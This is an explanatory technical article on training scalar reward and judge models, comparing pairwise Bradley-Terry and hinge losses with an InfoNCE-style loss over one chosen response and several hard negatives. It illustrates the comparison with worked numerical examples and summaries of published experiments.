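# Training reward and judge models with one chosen response and several hard negatives

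## Scalar reward and judge models and how they learn from comparisons

A scalar reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use these scores to choose between candidate answers and to train other language models. Nobody can write down the correct score for an essay or a piece of advice, so reward models learn from comparisons. People or other AI models compare several responses to the same prompt and mark one as better (the chosen response) and another as worse (the rejected response, or negative).

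Most developers train on one pair of chosen and rejected responses at a time. Others train on one chosen response and several rejected ones at once, and pick or build the rejected ones to be hard to tell from the chosen one. They hope that a model trained to separate good answers from ones that only look good will stop giving credit for length, formatting or a confident tone.

### From language model to score

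An ordinary language model reads text from left to right in small pieces called tokens, computes a vector of numbers at each position, and uses that vector to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the prediction layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of the vector at the response's last token. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes this as the most common design.

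Only a reward model's output at the last token carries much information about which response is better. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained ordinary reward models from seven base models and tested them on held-out pairs. Given the full responses, the models scored the better one higher in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs. Given only the first half of each response, they did so in 48% to 60% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

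The simplest use of the score is best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning the score serves as the reward, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Flaws in the reward model therefore do more damage than in best-of-N sampling. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries in the labelers' judgment, but under heavy optimisation the scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

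Developers also use scores for automated evaluation, and a scalar model in that role is called a discriminative judge. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds for bias. A generative judge usually reads both responses together, and its verdict can depend on which came first. A scalar judge that scores each response separately cannot have this order bias, but it gives no reasons to check. Some developers use a second model so that they are more likely to notice gaming of the first. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models in production, describes a scalar model that supplies the reward for reinforcement learning and a second model that reads both responses together and helps with evaluation.

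### One prompt and three answers

Suppose the prompt is "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?", a question Zhou and colleagues use as an example. The scores below are invented, but a half-trained reward model could plausibly produce them.

| Answer | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer (chosen) | 0.9 is larger. | 2.0 |
| Off-topic answer (rejected) | Decimals are fun to learn. | −3.0 |
| Polished wrong answer (rejected) | **Analysis:** Both numbers begin with zero, so the digits after the point decide the matter. Since 11 is greater than 9, **0.11 is undoubtedly the larger number.** | 1.5 |

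The polished wrong answer is longer than the correct one, uses bold type and sounds confident. These are surface features, meaning properties that can sway a judge without making the answer better. Flattery is another surface feature. For example, if the user had written "I believe 0.11 is larger", a response could open by praising the user's insight.

Surface features such as length and style affect the scores of real reward models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers made small edits that improved existing summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. Larger models seem to be less affected by surface features. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the smaller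 models' scores depended more on style and less on overall quality.

A wrong verdict on the example may not come from a surface feature, though. Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment bias, where the verdict changes with irrelevant properties even though the responses' quality doesn't, from judgment error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality. To tell which occurred, one could shorten the polished wrong answer to "0.11 is larger." and score it again. If it now scores well below the correct answer, the polish caused the wrong verdict. If it still scores higher, the model is probably bad at comparing decimals.

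A hard negative is a rejected response that the current model scores close to, or above, the chosen one. The polished wrong answer, which scores half a point below the short correct answer, is a hard negative, but the off-topic answer is not. Hardness depends on the model as well as the text, so a negative that is hard at the start of training may be easy by the end. Even the bare answer "0.11 is larger." would be hard for a model that is weak at arithmetic. Developers can search for hard negatives among a model's own samples or write them deliberately.

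### The Bradley-Terry and hinge losses

The usual training objective goes back to a 1952 statistics paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. Their model gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is the exponential of a score $r$, the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ for prompt $x$ is

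$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the score gap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players likewise gives the odds of a win. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

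$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The short correct answer scores 2.0 and the polished wrong one scores 1.5, a gap of 0.5. The model gives the correct answer a 62% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.47. Against the off-topic answer, the gap is 5.0 and the loss is only 0.007. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

The hinge loss does stop. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, write it for reward models as

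$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))\big),$$

where $m$ is a margin that the developer fixes in advance. With $m = 1$, the pair with the polished wrong answer has a loss of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The pair with the off-topic answer already clears the margin, so its loss is exactly zero and it has no further effect on training.

Both losses depend only on the gap between scores. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes neither loss, so a score of 2.0 does not by itself mean that a response is good. Developers often set a zero point afterwards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt without changing the losses, so comparisons within a prompt do not directly teach a model to rank answers to different prompts against each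 other.

### From four-way choices to pairs

In the 2017 paper on human preferences, people watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which they preferred. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to language models at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed labelers four responses to each prompt and asked for the best, because reading the prompt takes time and four options yield more information per reading. They had also found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent grades on an absolute scale.

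Their reward model learned from all four responses together through a four-way softmax. The loss is the negative log of the winner's softmax probability, which is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With two responses, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, and with one chosen and several rejected responses, it has the InfoNCE form. Reward models for language models have therefore been trained against multiple negatives from the start, or nearly so.

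The 2019 work did not select negatives for difficulty. The rejected responses were ordinary samples, and many of the comparisons must have been close. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, and they agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Some of the rejected samples were probably as good as the chosen one, yet the softmax treats them as wrong. The summarization models also picked up a surface feature, copying whole sentences from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

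OpenAI's 2020 summarization project switched to pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, went back to showing people many responses but kept the pairwise loss. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the team split each ranking into all its possible pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. At first they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed this. It also took much less compute, because the model had to process each response only once.

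The InstructGPT recipe resembles the four-way softmax, but it also trains the model to rank the rejected responses against each other. With four responses, only three of the six pairs include the best one, and with nine, only 8 of the 36 do. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) treats each full ranking as a single observation, using the Plackett-Luce model, in which one softmax picks the best response, another picks the best of the remainder, and so on down the list. The Starling chat models used a loss of this kind, but Lambert judges that none of the many modifications to the standard loss has become a best practice.

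### Pairs as the current default

Most developers still use pairwise Bradley-Terry training. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for pairwise preference data, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines scalar and generative reward models, also presents it as the common way to model preferences. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their 72-billion-parameter reward model this way on 82,000 pairs. The scalar model in *CharacterFlywheel* was trained with the same loss, as were the reward models in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), a paper about how to weight training data.

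Part of the reason may be that other losses have shown little advantage. In 2024 Liu and colleagues trained the same 27-billion-parameter model with eight different losses and scored each version on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected pairs. Bradley-Terry came first with 93.8, a version with a temperature (a number that divides the score gap) got 93.7, and hinge got 93.3. These differences are small. When the team later removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark's, the Bradley-Terry model's score changed by half a point, as much as its lead over hinge. All eight losses compared one chosen response with one rejected response, so the experiment did not test training against several negatives at once.

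The strongest argument for staying with pairs probably comes from the follow-up, *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight models using only the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million carefully filtered pairs. The best of them beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks, which they credit to the data. This is good evidence that a plain pairwise loss can produce a top score, but it doesn't show whether another loss would have done better on the same responses.

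Evaluation has moved back towards Ziegler's format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and gets credit only if the correct one scores highest, so random scoring earns 25% instead of 50%. This is a good deal harder than judging pairs. A model that gets each pair right 90% of the time would pass only 73% of these tests if its errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, so the actual figure would be somewhat higher. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, and the correct answers should get similar scores.

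One of the 2025 Skywork models ranked first in Malik and colleagues' published results with 84.1%, ahead of the best generative judge at 82.1%. Pairwise training can evidently carry over to a test with three negatives. The same model scored only 66.3% on precise instruction following, where the rejected responses break an explicit constraint in the prompt, such as a ban on using a particular letter.

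## The loss over one chosen and many rejected responses, compared with pairwise losses

The InfoNCE-style loss adds a temperature and deliberately selected hard negatives to the softmax that Ziegler and colleagues applied to four-way choices. InfoNCE stands for Information Noise Contrastive Estimation, a common way to learn representations of text and images by training a model to pick, from several items, the one that belongs with a given input. For a reward model, the input is the prompt, the items are responses to it, and the scalar score measures how well a response fits.

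### The formula and its gradients

Let $s_c$ be the score of the chosen response and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the scores of $n$ rejected responses to the same prompt. Dividing every score by the temperature $\tau$ and taking the softmax gives the chosen response the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{e^{s_c/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i/\tau}},$$

and the loss is $-\log p_c$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_c/\tau}$ leaves only score gaps:

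$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-(s_c - s_i)/\tau}\Big).$$

With one negative, the sum has a single term and the loss equals $-\log \sigma\big((s_c - s_1)/\tau\big)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the scores divided by $\tau$. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the loss at $\tau = 1$ to train a reward model for questions about images and video. They point out that they can mix pairs and longer lists in one training run because a pair is a special case of the loss.

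To see what the loss does to each score, it helps to write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{s_c}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s_c/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big).$$

A rejected response's score appears only inside the logarithm. Differentiating the logarithm gives $e^{s_i/\tau}$ over the whole sum, times $1/\tau$, which is that response's own softmax probability $p_i$ divided by $\tau$. The chosen score also appears in the first term, which contributes an extra $-1/\tau$:

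$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{p_i}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_c} = \frac{p_c - 1}{\tau} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

Training moves each score against its derivative, so it pushes each negative's score down with strength $p_i/\tau$ and the chosen response's score up with the sum of those strengths. These pushes sum to zero, so this loss, like the pairwise ones, trains only the differences between scores.

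These pushes act on individual scores, but a model can't change its scores independently because they all come from the same weights. An update that lowers the score of one polished wrong answer will usually also lower the scores of other answers that the model represents similarly.

### Four responses under three losses

This example reuses the earlier prompt, "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?", with one correct answer and three wrong or useless ones. The scores are again invented. The table shows the push on each score at $\tau = 1$ under the InfoNCE-style loss, under the sum of three Bradley-Terry losses that each compare the chosen response with one negative, and under three hinge losses with a margin of 1.

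| Response | Score | InfoNCE-style | Summed Bradley-Terry | Summed hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer (chosen) | 2.0 | +0.432 | +0.515 | +1 |
| Polished wrong answer | 1.5 | −0.345 | −0.378 | −1 |
| "0.11 is larger." | 0.0 | −0.077 | −0.119 | 0 |
| "I can't answer that." | −2.0 | −0.010 | −0.018 | 0 |

The softmax probabilities are 0.568 for the correct answer and 0.345, 0.077 and 0.010 for the negatives. At $\tau = 1$, the downward push on each negative equals its softmax probability. The Bradley-Terry push on a negative is $\sigma(s_i - s_c)$, the model's probability that the negative beats the correct answer when only those two are compared.

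The hinge loss differs from the other losses here. Only the polished wrong answer lies within the margin, and it gets the full push of 1. It would get the same push if its gap were 0.99 or if it outscored the correct answer by ten points, and none once its gap passed 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the usual argument for this cutoff, that the model wastes no capacity on pairs it has already separated.

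The other two columns look similar. Bradley-Terry training also concentrates on hard pairs, and Roitman describes its gradient as an implicit form of hard-example mining. In this example, the polished wrong answer receives 80% of the downward push under the InfoNCE-style loss and 73% under summed Bradley-Terry. That would be a rather small gain if the only reason for using the softmax were to give hard negatives more weight.

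The main difference is that in the softmax, the push on each negative depends on the scores of the other negatives. Suppose the polished wrong answer's score rises from 1.5 to 3.0 and nothing else changes. Under the InfoNCE-style loss, the push on that answer grows to 0.702, and the push on "0.11 is larger." drops from 0.077 to 0.035, although its own gap hasn't changed. Under summed Bradley-Terry, the push on "0.11 is larger." stays at 0.119, because each pair's gradient depends on that pair alone, as it also does under the hinge loss. The softmax probabilities of the negatives can't add up to more than 1, so their combined push never exceeds $1/\tau$, however many there are. With pairwise losses, the combined push can grow in proportion to the number of negatives.

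A short identity connects the two:

$$p_i = \sigma\big((s_i - s_c)/\tau\big) \times (p_c + p_i).$$

The softmax push on a negative equals its Bradley-Terry push times the probability that either the chosen response or that negative ranks first in the group. For the polished wrong answer, this is 0.378 × 0.913 = 0.345.

When the chosen response is far ahead, $p_c$ is close to 1, the multiplier hardly matters, and the two losses give nearly the same pushes. They differ when the model is badly wrong. If the correct answer in the table scored −1.0 instead of 2.0, summed Bradley-Terry would push the three negatives down by 0.924, 0.731 and 0.269, and the softmax would push them down by 0.749, 0.167 and 0.023. Bradley-Terry would push the two highest negatives almost equally, while the softmax would mostly push the top one until its score came down. So I expect the choice of loss to matter most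 early in training, or on prompts where several negatives keep outscoring the chosen response.

### Luce's choice rule, rankings and ListNet

The softmax is also a model of how people choose, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. Luce's choice rule extends the Bradley-Terry model to any number of options. It gives each option a probability equal to its share of the set's total strength. If each response has strength $e^{s/\tau}$, the chosen response's share is $p_c$.

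Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, describe one process that would produce such choices. Each response has a base score that everyone shares. For each person, every response also gets an independent random bonus drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the person picks the response with the highest total. The probability of each pick is then the softmax of the base scores. If labelers choose this way, minimising the InfoNCE-style loss at $\tau = 1$ is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

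The Plackett-Luce model applies the rule to each place in a ranking in turn, so the probability of the full ranking is a product of softmaxes:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{(j)}}},$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the score of the response in place $k$. For the four responses in the table, ranked in the order shown, the factors are 0.568, 0.798, 0.881 and 1, and their product is 0.40. The InfoNCE-style loss keeps only the first factor. It has nothing to say about whether a polished wrong answer is better or worse than a refusal. This is convenient when a developer has built the negatives to be wrong and nobody has ranked them. When a full ranking does exist, the loss throws some of it away. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents two losses that use all of it, one based on the Plackett-Luce likelihood and the other the sum over all pairs,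 as in InstructGPT.

ListNet, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2007 for ranking search results, is closely related to the InfoNCE-style loss. It turns the relevance labels of a list of documents into one softmax distribution and the model's scores into another, then trains the model to minimize the cross-entropy between them. If the label distribution puts all its weight on one document, the two losses are the same. When a prompt has several good answers, a developer can use ListNet to divide the weight among them, whereas the InfoNCE-style loss treats all but one as wrong.

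### Splitting one choice into pairs

Suppose a labeler picks the best of four responses. A developer can train on the choice directly with a four-way softmax, or split it into three pairs, the winner against each loser, and train with Bradley-Terry. If people follow Luce's rule, the split still leads to the right scores, even though the three pairs come from one decision and are not independent.

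Take 1,000 labelers who choose by Luce's rule with the scores in the table. About 568 of them pick the short correct answer and 345 pick the polished wrong one. After splitting, these two responses appear together in a pair only when one of them won, which happens 913 times. The correct answer wins 568 of those, or 62.2%. The Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 0.5 is also 62.2%. The same holds for any two responses $i$ and $j$, because the other options cancel:

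$$\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The true gap therefore minimises the expected loss on every pair, so the true scores minimise the sum over all pairs. The split is statistically consistent, meaning that it recovers the right gaps with enough data.

If many people choose among the same four responses, and the model can set the four scores freely, both losses give the same score gaps, even on a finite sample. The gap between two responses is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of times each was chosen. A real reward model sees each prompt only once or a few times and has to fit all prompts with one set of parameters. The two losses then weight the same evidence differently and can produce different models.

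*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* analyses how much splitting costs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assume that labelers rank K responses according to Plackett-Luce and that the true reward is a linear function of known features. They compare the full K-wise likelihood with Bradley-Terry on all K(K−1)/2 pairs. They prove three things:

- Both methods converge to the true reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rankings.
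- As the data grows, the K-wise likelihood has the smaller variance, so it needs fewer rankings to reach a given accuracy.
- For finite samples, their guarantee for the K-wise likelihood is actually the weaker one, because its error bound grows with the square of K. They think that this comes from a loose proof and not from a real weakness.

The theorem on variance covers full rankings, not first choices, but the reason behind it is general. When the assumed model is correct, no well-behaved estimator is more efficient than maximum likelihood on large samples. Under Luce's rule, the maximum likelihood loss for a first choice is the softmax loss. So if Luce's rule holds and the data is plentiful, the InfoNCE-style loss should be at least as efficient as winner-against-loser pairs. The theorem doesn't establish how large any advantage is in practice.

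These arguments also apply poorly to hard negatives that a developer has written to be wrong. Luce's rule describes people who sometimes pick one response and sometimes another, but a constructed negative loses every time by design. The labels therefore carry no information about how much better the chosen response is. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove a related result that if the better option always wins, comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. The efficiency theorem is a decent argument for using the softmax on human choices, but a much weaker one for using it on constructed negatives.

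### Where the choice rule fails: duplicated responses

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on the other options in the set. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption fails when some options are near-copies of each other.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with guesses at a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. If "feline" is added as a third option with an equal score, Luce's rule gives each option a third. The predicted share for "dog" therefore falls from a half to a third, even though "feline" is just another word for "cat". Dog lovers would still pick "dog", and cat lovers would split their votes between "cat" and "feline".

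The same vote-splitting can make a reward model give higher scores to the answers that most annotators like less. Xu and colleagues collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, whose answers tended to be brief, and from GPT-4, whose answers tended to be more informative. They tested two kinds of training example, and in both a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers. The reward model scored GPT-4's answers higher when each example had one answer from each model, but it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher when each example had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

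For example, if 70% of annotators prefer the informative style and pick at random among the three informative answers, each of those wins 23.3% of the time and the brief answer wins 30%. The softmax loss fits these frequencies, so the brief answer scores about 0.25 points higher than each informative one. With three informative answers, the brief one scores highest whenever the majority preferring the informative style is smaller than 75%.

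Splitting the choice into winner-against-loser pairs doesn't help. The brief answer wins 30% of the time and beats three informative answers each time, for 0.9 wins per prompt. An informative answer wins 70% of the time but beats the brief one only once, for 0.7 wins, so the brief answer is again ahead by 0.25. If annotators ranked all four answers, the 70% who prefer an informative answer would put the brief one last, and it would lose 2.1 pairs per prompt and win 0.9. Asking about each pair separately would also give the right order. The wrong order comes from keeping only the first choice, whichever loss the developer uses.

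Near-duplicate responses can also distort rewards learned from pairwise data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, under the standard regularised maximum likelihood method, adding a near-copy of an existing response can change the learned rewards substantially. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this to a similarity between Bradley-Terry learning and the Borda count, a voting rule that is also sensitive to near-duplicate candidates, and notes that language models naturally produce many near-copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the data and more weight to distinctive ones. In an experiment with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the output of the standard method significantly more than that of the weighted one.

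Duplicates do a different kind of harm when there is one chosen response and several built negatives. If a second copy of the polished wrong answer is added to the example in the table, the two copies together get a push of 0.513, up from 0.345 for one, and the push on "0.11 is larger." falls from 0.077 to 0.057. Five paraphrases of one mistake would likewise weaken the push on the other mistakes in the group. Summed Bradley-Terry would double the push on the polished answer, from 0.378 to 0.755, but would not change the push on the others.

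A near-copy of the chosen response among the negatives is worse. If it also scores 2.0, it gets a push of 0.362, which is larger than the push on any response in the group that is actually wrong. The chosen response also can't get a probability above one half unless the model learns to tell the two apart. Removing near-duplicates before training seems like an easy precaution in either case.

### Experiments on lists and pairs

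Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, come close to directly testing whether a listwise loss beats a pairwise one on the same lists. They trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. At regular intervals, a vision-language model (GPT-5.6 Luna) ranked K images of the scene by progress on the task. One version of the reward model learned from each ranking through the Plackett-Luce likelihood. The other split each ranking into all its pairs and used Bradley-Terry. Both versions used the same number of queries and the same list length, but each run collected its own images, so the lists were not identical.

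The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Task | K | Plackett-Luce | Split Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Drawer Open | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Drawer Open | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Door Close | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Door Close | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Door Close | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Button Press | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Button Press | 4 | 41% | 45% |
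| Button Press | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The split loss has the higher average in six of the nine comparisons, and its overall mean is 54%, against 52% for Plackett-Luce. Only the difference on Button Press with five images, 26% against 7%, is significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.045), and correcting for the number of comparisons raises p to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that keeping the full ranking may help when lists are longer, which is possible, although the split loss was ahead by eight points on Drawer Open with five images.

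The experiment is too small to rule out a useful difference in either direction, with standard errors as high as 22 percentage points. In a follow-up on Drawer Open with three images and a quarter of the queries, runs of the split version ended anywhere from 0% to 100%. Still, the experiment makes a large and dependable advantage for Plackett-Luce unlikely in this setting.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier robotics paper, found something similar. It built ranked lists of behaviour segments and trained reward models on them with a pairwise loss and with a listwise loss over ten segments at a time. The pairwise loss was more stable and did better on most tasks, in one case reaching a 79% success rate compared with 18% for the listwise loss. In theory, the K-wise likelihood makes better use of the data, but in these experiments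 other factors, such as noise in the rankings or ease of optimisation, seem to have mattered more.

Both robotics papers used full rankings, so neither tested a softmax over the first choice alone. Yang and colleagues compared the two, and their model averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks when they trained it to pick the best response and 63.8% when they trained it on the whole ranking with Plackett-Luce. They conclude that training the model to identify the best response is more effective. The one-point gap is weak evidence for this, because swapping one common activation function for another in the scoring layer changed the average by about as much. Only 35% of their full training data had more than two responses, and the two losses are the same for pairs.

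Yang and colleagues also report a much larger gap between their method and Bradley-Terry, 64.8% against 54.0% on one base model. Their model takes all the candidates in one sequence, so a response's score can depend on the responses before it, while the Bradley-Terry baseline scored each response separately. Because the comparison changed both the loss and the architecture, the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. On a second base model the gap shrank to 65.1% against 63.0%, and the Bradley-Terry version was ahead on all three of the existing image benchmarks, which consist of pairs.

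### Two methods with similar names

Papers on reward models also use "contrastive" for a loss on embeddings, the vectors that a model computes before its last layer turns them into a score. Such a loss makes the vectors of related texts more similar and those of unrelated texts less similar. Chen et al. (2024) added one to ordinary reward-model training as an auxiliary term. The similarity of two vectors doesn't indicate which response is better, so the model still needs a preference loss to learn the ranking, whereas the InfoNCE-style loss on scores is itself the preference loss. A developer could use both methods, but a result for one is not evidence about the other.

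Another group of methods applies an InfoNCE-type loss to the language model that writes the responses, usually called the policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, introduced one under the name InfoNCA. It has no separate reward model. The score of a response is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

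where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Lowering a negative's score here means making the model less likely to write it. In a scalar reward model, it only changes a number that some other system will read.

InfoNCA also labels responses differently. Each of the K responses has a numerical rating, and a softmax over the ratings gives each response a target probability, much as in ListNet. If K is 2 and the softmax is so sharp that the better response gets all the probability, the loss becomes that of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training a policy directly on preference pairs. DPO is thus a special case of InfoNCA, just as Bradley-Terry is a special case of the InfoNCE-style loss.

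Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCA on four responses per prompt with DPO on pairs from the same kind of data. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers out of 10, InfoNCA scored 7.63. DPO scored 7.34 with one pair per prompt, 7.22 with three pairs and 7.38 with all six. But in direct comparisons with the one-pair DPO model, the three-pair version won 58.1% of the time and InfoNCA 56.9%. InfoNCA also learned from the responses' ratings, while DPO learned only which response was better, so InfoNCA's higher MT-Bench score may be due more to the ratings than to the softmax. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching language models to follow complex instructions, uses a similar policy loss with one correct response and several incorrect ones, and reports that several negatives work better than one. Because that result is for a policy loss, it only suggests that several negatives might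 also help scalar reward models.

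## What happens to the scores of hard negatives

Training a reward model may widen the gaps between the chosen response and the hard negatives without lowering the negatives' own scores. The gradients push those scores down, and they would fall if each response's score could change independently, but the model computes all its scores from the same weights. The labels also don't determine how the negatives should rank against each other.

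### Free scores over the course of training

Take the four answers to "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?" again, and suppose that training could change each score independently. The push on a negative is proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. In the limit of small gradient steps, this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, e^{-s_i/\tau} = \frac{1}{\tau^2 Z}, \qquad Z = e^{s_c/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/\tau}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every negative, so $e^{-s_i/\tau}$ grows by the same amount for all of them. The table shows the scores at $\tau = 1$ once the correct answer reaches a probability of 98.5%. The last column shows where hinge training with a margin of 1 would stop.

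| Response | Start | InfoNCE-style | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer (chosen) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Polished wrong answer | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.25 |
| "0.11 is larger." | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| "I can't answer that." | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.0 |

The score of the polished wrong answer falls by 1.7 points, that of the blunt wrong answer by 0.7 and that of the refusal by 0.1. The polished wrong answer is the hard negative, and its drop is about two thirds of the total.

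The negatives' scores also move closer together. Their order stays the same, but their range shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.9, and with unlimited training it would shrink to zero. Summed Bradley-Terry losses have much the same effect once the chosen response is well ahead. Hinge training stops as soon as the polished wrong answer scores one point below the chosen response, and it doesn't change the scores of the other two negatives.

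The softmax loss keeps pushing the negatives' scores down throughout training, but more and more weakly. In the example, the combined downward push has dropped from 0.432 to 0.015. The score gaps keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so a large gap may reflect long training more than strong evidence.

### Why a hard negative's score can rise

*RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for ranking models, points out that the softmax loss is shift-invariant, like the pairwise logistic loss. The bias in a reward model's last layer adds the same constant to every score, so it gets no gradient.

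Suppose an update makes the model give higher scores to answers that name one of the two numbers, as both the correct answer and the polished wrong one do. Their scores might rise from 2.0 and 1.5 to 6.0 and 3.0. The gap would then grow from 0.5 to 3.0, and the loss on this pair would fall from 0.47 to 0.05, even though the hard negative's score doubled.

The level can also drift downwards. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in policies, where DPO and InfoNCA tend to make every response less likely, including the best one, while the gaps between responses grow. Their alternative, NCA, trains the model to predict whether a single response came from an ideal policy or from the original model. This fixes the level, and in practice the preferred responses did not become less likely. NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench, slightly below InfoNCA, so fixing the level brought no clear gain in chat quality.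 However, Chen and colleagues found it particularly helpful for mathematics and coding.

Drift may also cause problems during training. *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* reports, from both theory and experiments, that training ranking models is unstable because their scores are free to shift.

### No order among the negatives

Because the labels don't rank the negatives, an essay with one factual slip counts as no better than an essay on the wrong subject.

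Kimouche and Touila (2026), in *Cascading Circle Loss*, encountered this problem in legal search. If a lawyer asks about penalties for late delivery, one clause answers the question, while the liability cap and the force majeure clause are relevant but don't answer it. Kimouche and Touila argue that InfoNCE doesn't suit a partly relevant clause, because training would push its score too high as the chosen item and too low as a negative. They therefore leave such clauses out of the softmax and add a second loss, which sorts them by relevance and requires each to outscore the next by a margin proportional to the difference in relevance.

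This solution needs graded labels. Kimouche and Touila had human experts pick the best clause and took the intermediate grades from a majority vote of three language models, because experts often disagree on fine grades. *BiXSE* (2025), a paper on text retrieval, also uses graded labels in place of the binary ones that InfoNCE relies on. A developer of reward models could give intermediate grades to answers that use the right method but contain a small error.

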